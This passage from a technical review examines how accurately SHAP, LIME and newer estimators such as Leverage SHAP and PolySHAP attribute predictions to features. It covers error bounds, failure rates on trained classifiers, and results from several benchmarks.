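The result is bad for anyone who needs the exact order, but SHAP did much better than chance. A random order would get half of the pairs wrong on average, which is 7.5 pairs for six features, 18 for nine and 22.5 for ten. SHAP got fewer pairs wrong than this random average for at least 3,188 of the 3,200 inputs. Four wrong pairs are also a smaller share of the total when there are more features, at 27% of the pairs in corral and 9% in par5+5.

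The source of the errors is harder to identify. The experimental section describes a test of the public version of the package but doesn't specify which explainer was used. If it was Kernel SHAP with its default budget, the test covered every coalition, because none of the datasets has more than ten features. In that case, sampling coalitions can't explain the wrong pairs. Differences in the background rows seem a more likely cause, along with the lasso if it was active.

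Ties may also add to the error count. The class in par5+5 depends on whether an odd number of the first five features are 1, and the other five are noise. If a tree learned this rule perfectly, the first five features would have equal exact scores at every input and the noise features would all score zero. Twenty of the 45 pairs would then be tied. If the count required tied features to be in one particular order, a tool that broke ties at random would have about ten pairs marked wrong without making any real mistake.

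The trained tree for par5+5 used all ten features, so it can't have learned the rule in this simple form. Its exact scores may still include many near-ties, which a small error could reverse. Such a reversal counts the same as a swap between the highest and lowest scores. Also reporting the size of the errors would show how much of the disagreement matters.

### Newer estimators and their error bounds

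When Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, nobody had proved how accurate Kernel SHAP was for a given number of evaluated coalitions. Their method, Leverage SHAP, keeps the regression but samples coalitions according to their leverage scores, which measure how much each row of data can influence a regression. The scores have a simple form here, so the method amounts to picking a size at random and then a random coalition of that size.

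Kernel SHAP samples very small and very large coalitions more often than Leverage SHAP does. With ten features, about 20% of Kernel SHAP's draws are single features and 7% are coalitions of five, whereas Leverage SHAP draws each size 11% of the time.

For a fixed probability of failure, Musco and Witter prove that a number of evaluations proportional to $m\log m+m/\varepsilon$ is enough to bring the regression error within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of its minimum. This translates into a bound on the scores themselves:

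$$\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\le \varepsilon\, m\, R,$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ is the estimated score, $\phi_i$ the exact one, and $R$ the regression error that remains with the exact scores.

If there are no interactions, $R$ is zero and the estimates are exact. In the three-feature example, $R$ is 1/6 and the bound is $\varepsilon/2$. The fit that gave feature 3 a score of 1/2 has a squared error of 1/2, which corresponds to $\varepsilon=1$. Once $\varepsilon$ is small, halving the error bound takes about four times as many evaluations.

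In Musco and Witter's experiments, Leverage SHAP had about 50% less error on average than the shap package's Kernel SHAP. The advantage was especially large when there were many features relative to the number of evaluations, or when the coalition values were noisy. Musco and Witter cite later work by other researchers that proved bounds of this kind for Kernel SHAP as well.

A bound like this limits the error in an unused feature's score but doesn't force the score to be zero. A bound on the relative error would, because an estimate within 10% of the exact score has to be zero when the exact score is zero. But Musco and Witter point out that estimating Shapley values with this kind of guarantee is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to provide it for every model.

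Regression-adjusted estimators, introduced in 2025, reduce the error by modelling interactions. They fit a flexible model, such as boosted trees, to the sampled coalition values, calculate that model's Shapley values exactly, and then estimate a correction for whatever the model missed. The correction compares coalitions that contain a feature with coalitions that don't, but these can also differ in their other features, so a feature the classifier doesn't use can still get a small score by chance.

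PolySHAP (2026) adds interaction terms to Kernel SHAP's regression. The PolySHAP paper proves that paired sampling gives the same estimates as a regression with terms for every pair of features. This explains why pairing worked in the three-feature example, where only two features interact, and failed in the four-feature example, where three do. PolySHAP can include higher-order terms, but each adds a coefficient to estimate.

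### What more computation can fix

Evaluating more feature orders or coalitions brings the estimates closer to the exact scores for the chosen background rows. Kernel SHAP no longer gives credit to unused features once it has evaluated every coalition. Using more background rows brings the exact scores closer to those for the full data.

None of this removes the violations that come from the exact scores. For the toy classifier, more computation makes the error more consistent. A single pass of permutation sampling leaves *d* out of the explanation a third of the time, but after many passes the score for *d* settles at 0.026. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that exact SHAP scores can also mislead users about which features have more influence.

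In Huang and Marques-Silva's datasets, the two kinds of error can also occur separately. SHAP's ranking came closest to the exact one on mux6, matching it fully for 50 of the 64 inputs, yet the exact scores ranked a logically irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 38 inputs. On mof3710, SHAP misordered more than four pairs of features for every input, but the exact scores ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for only 32 of 1,024 inputs. A better estimator would therefore help a great deal on mof3710 but very little on mux6.

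## How often the properties fail in trained classifiers

Most of the failures described so far come from classifiers small enough to write out as a table. Albini and colleagues also counted failures on seven larger classifiers. They trained five of these on data and took the other two, Insurance and Child, from a public repository of Bayesian networks. The seven are of four types:

- naive Bayes, for Shuttle (spacecraft control) and German (credit risk)
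- tree-augmented naive Bayes, in which a feature can also depend on one other feature, for California (house prices)
- chains of Bayesian network classifiers, for Insurance and Child
- chains of decision trees, for HELOC (home equity credit lines) and LendingClub (personal loans)

The experiment used SHAP and LIME to explain 100 inputs for each classifier. Every nonzero score counted as a reason, meaning a link from a feature to a class variable. The experiment measured the average percentage of reasons that broke each property.

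| Data set | Classifier | Naive, SHAP | Naive, LIME | Structural, SHAP | Structural, LIME | Sign, SHAP | Sign, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | naive Bayes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.43 | 17.14 |
| German | naive Bayes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54.56 | 49.55 |
| California | tree-augmented | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.75 | 16.75 |
| Insurance | Bayesian chain | 0 | 59.56 | 67.07 | 89.26 | 78.77 | 93.07 |
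| Child | Bayesian chain | 0 | 63.74 | 70.97 | 89.59 | 75.35 | 91.16 |
| HELOC | decision tree chain | 51.77 | 62.21 | 100 | 100 | 94.42 | 97.87 |
| LendingClub | decision tree chain | 16.19 | 72.95 | 100 | 100 | 94.47 | 98.57 |

### Irrelevant features

The theory predicts the zeros for naive accuracy on Shuttle and German, whose classifiers are naive Bayes with two classes. The zeros for California are more informative because its classifier is tree-augmented, which allows features to interact.

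SHAP violates naive accuracy on both decision tree chains in Albini and colleagues' table. More than half of its reasons on HELOC, and about a sixth on LendingClub, are features that cannot change the probability. Albini and colleagues summarise the results by saying that LIME often violates naive accuracy and SHAP does not, which is true of Insurance and Child but not of these two chains.

The pattern probably arises because SHAP gives a score of zero to features that a classifier never uses, but not to features that it uses only at other inputs. LIME gives weight to both. In a Bayesian chain, many features have no influence on a given class variable, so LIME's sampling noise alone would produce many failures there. A decision tree tests only the features along one path for any given input, but SHAP can still give weight to features on other paths because it averages over inputs that follow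 them. This explanation is an inference from the totals, which don't separate the two kinds of irrelevant feature.

The numbers for Child fit this explanation well. Direct links make up 29.03% of SHAP's reasons and 10.41% of LIME's. If both methods included the same direct links, SHAP produced only 36% as many reasons as LIME. The shares of reasons with accurate signs, 24.65% for SHAP and 8.84% for LIME, give the same ratio, as do Rago and colleagues' earlier counts for Child. The share of LIME's reasons that can change the probability is also 36%, so SHAP's explanations probably contained nearly all of LIME's relevant reasons and none of the irrelevant ones.

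On Insurance, the same calculation suggests that SHAP gave 33% as many reasons as LIME, but 40% of LIME's reasons were relevant. SHAP therefore seems to have left out about a fifth of the relevant features, which does not violate naive accuracy.

SHAP's zeros on the Bayesian chains are still surprising. In the toy chain, the violations for *d* and *h* arise because the second classifier receives only the predicted value of *c*. On Child, 71% of SHAP's reasons link a feature to a class variable that the feature doesn't feed directly, but each of these features could still change that variable's probability. If the chain passed on only predicted values, we would expect at least some of these features to have no effect. The software may have passed on probabilities instead.

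### Links and signs

Structural accuracy fails on all four chains, largely by definition. LIME and SHAP link the original features directly to the class, but in a chain many of those features go through another class variable first. Even an explanation of the toy classifier that named only *s* and *n*, the two relevant features, would fail for *n*. The 100% failure rate on HELOC and LendingClub suggests that no feature fed directly into the class being explained. If so, any method that explained that class by the original features would also fail 100% of the time, however good its scores were.

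SDA-SHAP and SDA-LIME, the versions that score each direct link separately, give the same explanations as ordinary SHAP and LIME on the first three data sets. The table gives their naive and sign failure rates on the chains, in percent:

| Data set | Naive, SDA-SHAP | Naive, SDA-LIME | Sign, SDA-SHAP | Sign, SDA-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0 | 0 | 41.77 | 42.56 |
| Child | 0 | 0 | 21.18 | 21.18 |
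| HELOC | 25.60 | 31.21 | 77.88 | 82.09 |
| LendingClub | 0 | 0 | 52.26 | 57.63 |

On LendingClub, the naive failures disappear when each link gets its own score, so they probably arise between the trees, as the failure for *h* does in the toy chain. On HELOC, about half of SHAP's failure rate remains, which suggests that the remaining failures involve features that a single tree uses only on other paths.

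Sign failures remain common even with separate links. Many of them probably come from the middle values of features with more than two values. Shuttle allows a rough check. In the public version of the data, four of its six features have two values and the other two have four. Exact SHAP gives two-valued features the right sign in naive Bayes, so the failures should come from the four-valued ones. If their values are equally common and all have different effects, each of these features fails at its two middle values, or half the time. That averages one failure among the six reasons per input, or 16.7%, close to the measured 16.43% and 17.14%.

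This would also explain why SHAP and LIME have identical rates on California. If both methods give every feature a positive or negative score, both fail wherever a feature has mixed effects, regardless of the score's sign.

On HELOC, 5.58% of SHAP's reasons meet the sign requirement. In 51.77% of them, the feature cannot change the probability at all. In the remaining 42.65%, the feature can change it, but not always in the direction that the sign indicates.

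### Small scores and discretised features

The percentages count tiny scores as much as large ones. This matters most for LIME on the Bayesian chains, where many of the failures probably come from random error in the scores of unused features. SHAP's failures on HELOC are harder to dismiss, because a feature that matters at other inputs can have a large score.

The table also covers only one classifier per data set and does not show how much the rates vary between inputs. A HELOC classifier with deeper or shallower trees could have a very different rate.

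Another limit is that the failure rates depend on how finely numerical features are divided. Albini and colleagues' definitions require a finite set of values for each feature, so a numerical feature such as income has to be split into ranges. With finer ranges, a feature has more alternative values, so at least one of them is more likely to change the probability, but they are less likely to all change it in the same direction. Finer ranges should therefore tend to reduce naive failures and increase sign failures.

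Discretisation can also change the scores themselves. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, divided one continuous feature, age, into ranges while keeping the classifier fixed. To account for random variation, Patel compared each change in score with the change from rerunning the same explainer on the same data. The change in SHAP's score for age exceeded this random variation in all six conditions, with median ratios of the former to the latter from 2.4 to 59. The change in LIME's raw score exceeded it in only two, partly because LIME varied more between runs.

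Discretisation caused a large change in SHAP scores, without changing the predicted class, for between 45% and 94% of inputs. But the ranking of features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. The experiment did not test whether any of the named features were irrelevant.

### Additive models with known contributions

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested LIME and SHAP on models for which they could calculate the right scores. These models add up separate terms, each depending on one feature or a small group of features, so the value of each term is its true contribution to the output.

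SHAP's scores are relative to an average, so Carmichael and Scheirer add the average contribution back before comparing them with the true values. For LIME, they multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. If a term depends on two features, they compare its value with the sum of the explainer's scores for both.

One study generated 2,000 synthetic models with between 2 and 1,024 features, of which up to 95% were unused. Every explainer's errors grew with the number of features and interactions, and SHAP did best overall. SHAP explained 91% of the models and LIME only 39%, mostly because LIME's altered inputs fell outside the range where some formulas are defined. LIME's average error appears to fall as the number of features grows only because the average leaves out the harder models, which LIME failed to explain.

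They also used real data to train smooth additive models, additive neural networks and, for images, a convolutional network. The table shows the average cosine distance between the explainer's contributions and the true ones. A distance of 0 means the two lists of contributions are proportional, and 1 means they are unrelated in direction.

| Data set | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | smooth additive | 0.709 | 0.001 |
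| Boston house prices | neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | smooth additive | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| HELOC | smooth additive | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| HELOC | neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| MNIST (digits) | convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

On HELOC, SHAP is almost perfect for an additive model when measured by cosine distance, but more than half of its reasons failed naive accuracy for a chain of decision trees. These results are compatible because both the models and the measures differ. An additive model has far fewer features that matter only at other inputs, and cosine distance barely changes when irrelevant features get small scores. On the toy classifier, half of SHAP's reasons are irrelevant, yet its scores have a cosine distance of only 0.017 from the scores of −0.200 for *s*, 0.234 for *n* and zero for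 the rest.

Adding up scores within a group can hide an error completely. All four features of the toy classifier interact, so they would form a single group. Because of local accuracy, the comparison would then find no error in SHAP's scores. Carmichael and Scheirer recognise this problem and report a separate measure of how closely the explainer's features match the model's terms.

Some of LIME's error also comes from how a contribution is defined. Suppose one term is $x^2$ and $x$ is 0.5, so the true contribution is 0.25. A line that matched the curve perfectly at that point would have a slope of 1, and multiplying the slope by $x$ gives 0.5. LIME's score would therefore be twice the true contribution even with a perfect local fit.

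Carmichael and Scheirer report errors in size and direction rather than the number of unused features with nonzero scores, which their test could in principle have counted. They treat a contribution as zero if all of its estimates are within a small tolerance, and they note that this tends to favour the explainers when a model has unused features. This rule is more forgiving than Albini and colleagues' and probably closer to how people read the scores.

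### Rankings on 40 tabular data sets

*Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) tests LIME and Kernel SHAP on linear regression models for 20 regression data sets, and on logistic regression and naive Bayes models for 20 classification data sets. For the classifiers, it explains the log-odds instead of the probability, because the log-odds are a sum with one term per feature. It uses each term as the feature's true score. In a linear or logistic regression, the term is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's value.

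They then ranked the features by absolute score and calculated the correlation between this ranking and the true one. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 |
| logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 |
| naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that people should not trust these explanations in their current state for high-stakes classification. This appears to conflict with Albini and colleagues' finding of no naive failures on naive Bayes classifiers.

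The low correlations may be due more to how a true score is defined than to LIME or SHAP. The log-odds of a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, like the output of a linear regression, so SHAP should do equally well on both. A difference in the data seems a more likely cause. Rahnama and colleagues rescaled numerical features to have an average of zero, but represented each category by an indicator that is 1 or 0. SHAP compares a feature with its average, while their true score compares it with zero. The two agree for the rescaled features but not for the indicators.

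Suppose a logistic regression uses income, with a coefficient of 1, and an indicator for self-employment, with a coefficient of 3, and 40% of people are self-employed. For an employee whose rescaled income is 0.5, the true scores are 0.5 for income and 0 for self-employment. SHAP gives 0.5 and −1.2, so it ranks self-employment as more important than income. But becoming self-employed would raise the employee's log-odds by 3, so it is hard to see why self-employment should rank below income, as it does in the true scores.

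The published results support this explanation. Six of the 20 classification data sets have only numerical features, and the other 14 include categories. Averaging the correlations separately for the two groups gives:

| Model | Explainer | Numerical features only | Some categorical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | LIME | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| logistic regression | SHAP | 0.68 | 0.01 |
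| naive Bayes | LIME | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| naive Bayes | SHAP | 0.50 | 0.11 |

For logistic regression, nearly all of the agreement comes from the six numerical data sets. But the indicators can't be the whole explanation, because SHAP's correlation was only 0.22 on Spambase, which has 58 numerical features.

The true scores also depend on how the data is scaled. When Rahnama and colleagues scaled numerical features by their minimum and maximum instead, LIME's average correlation for logistic regression fell from 0.258 to 0.165, although the classifiers' accuracy barely changed.

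A third method in the study, local permutation importance, raises further doubts about the measure. It replaces one feature at a time with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. A feature can get a nonzero score only if changing it alone changes the output, so the method always satisfies naive accuracy for the output it explains. In a linear model, its exact scores are SHAP's with the signs reversed. Since the study compared absolute values, the two methods should have had the same correlation for linear regression if they used the same background data. Their averages were 0.677 and 0.920, so the gap must come from the background data or the software rather than the methods' definitions.

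Like Carmichael and Scheirer's test, this one doesn't count the unused features that a method wrongly names. A method could rank all the important features correctly and still give every unused feature a small score, or it could name only relevant features but put them in the wrong order.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The terms of an additive model provide correct scores to compare explanations with, but many real models have more complicated interactions. *XAI-Units* (2025) introduces a benchmark that pairs synthetic data sets with neural networks built by hand to behave in a specified way. Each pair tests one type of behaviour, such as interactions or conflicts between features, and comes with correct scores. Building a network by hand guarantees that it behaves as intended, which training it on synthetic data would not.

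The *XAI-Units* benchmark measures how far an explainer's scores are from the correct ones. When features interact, as in a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, the correct scores depend on how one chooses to divide credit. Unused features require no such choice, so tests of this kind could also count how many of them an explainer wrongly names. *XAI-Units* acknowledges that results on handcrafted networks may not apply to real ones.

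*AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes a controlled benchmark for tabular data that takes the absolute value of every score and rescales the scores to add up to 1. This makes methods easier to compare, but removing the signs means the benchmark can't detect sign failures. The benchmark also runs LIME with 1,000 neighbours instead of the default 5,000, which should slightly more than double LIME's random error. LIME's scores for unused features would therefore look worse than at the default setting.

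Larger benchmarks often don't check explanations against correct scores. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and a feature-removal method on 32 data sets. They measured how faithful the explanations were to the model's predictions, how stable they were under small changes to the input, and how complex they were. The quality of explanations seemed to depend more on the complexity of the data set and the distribution of its features than on the model's predictive performance.

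Researchers can test the scores for any model by replacing the highest-scored features with neutral values and measuring how much the prediction changes. But the method that does best on this test may not be the one that best matches known true scores. Rahnama and colleagues made both comparisons on their logistic regressions. LIME's rankings were closest to the true scores on average, but local permutation importance did best on the replacement test.
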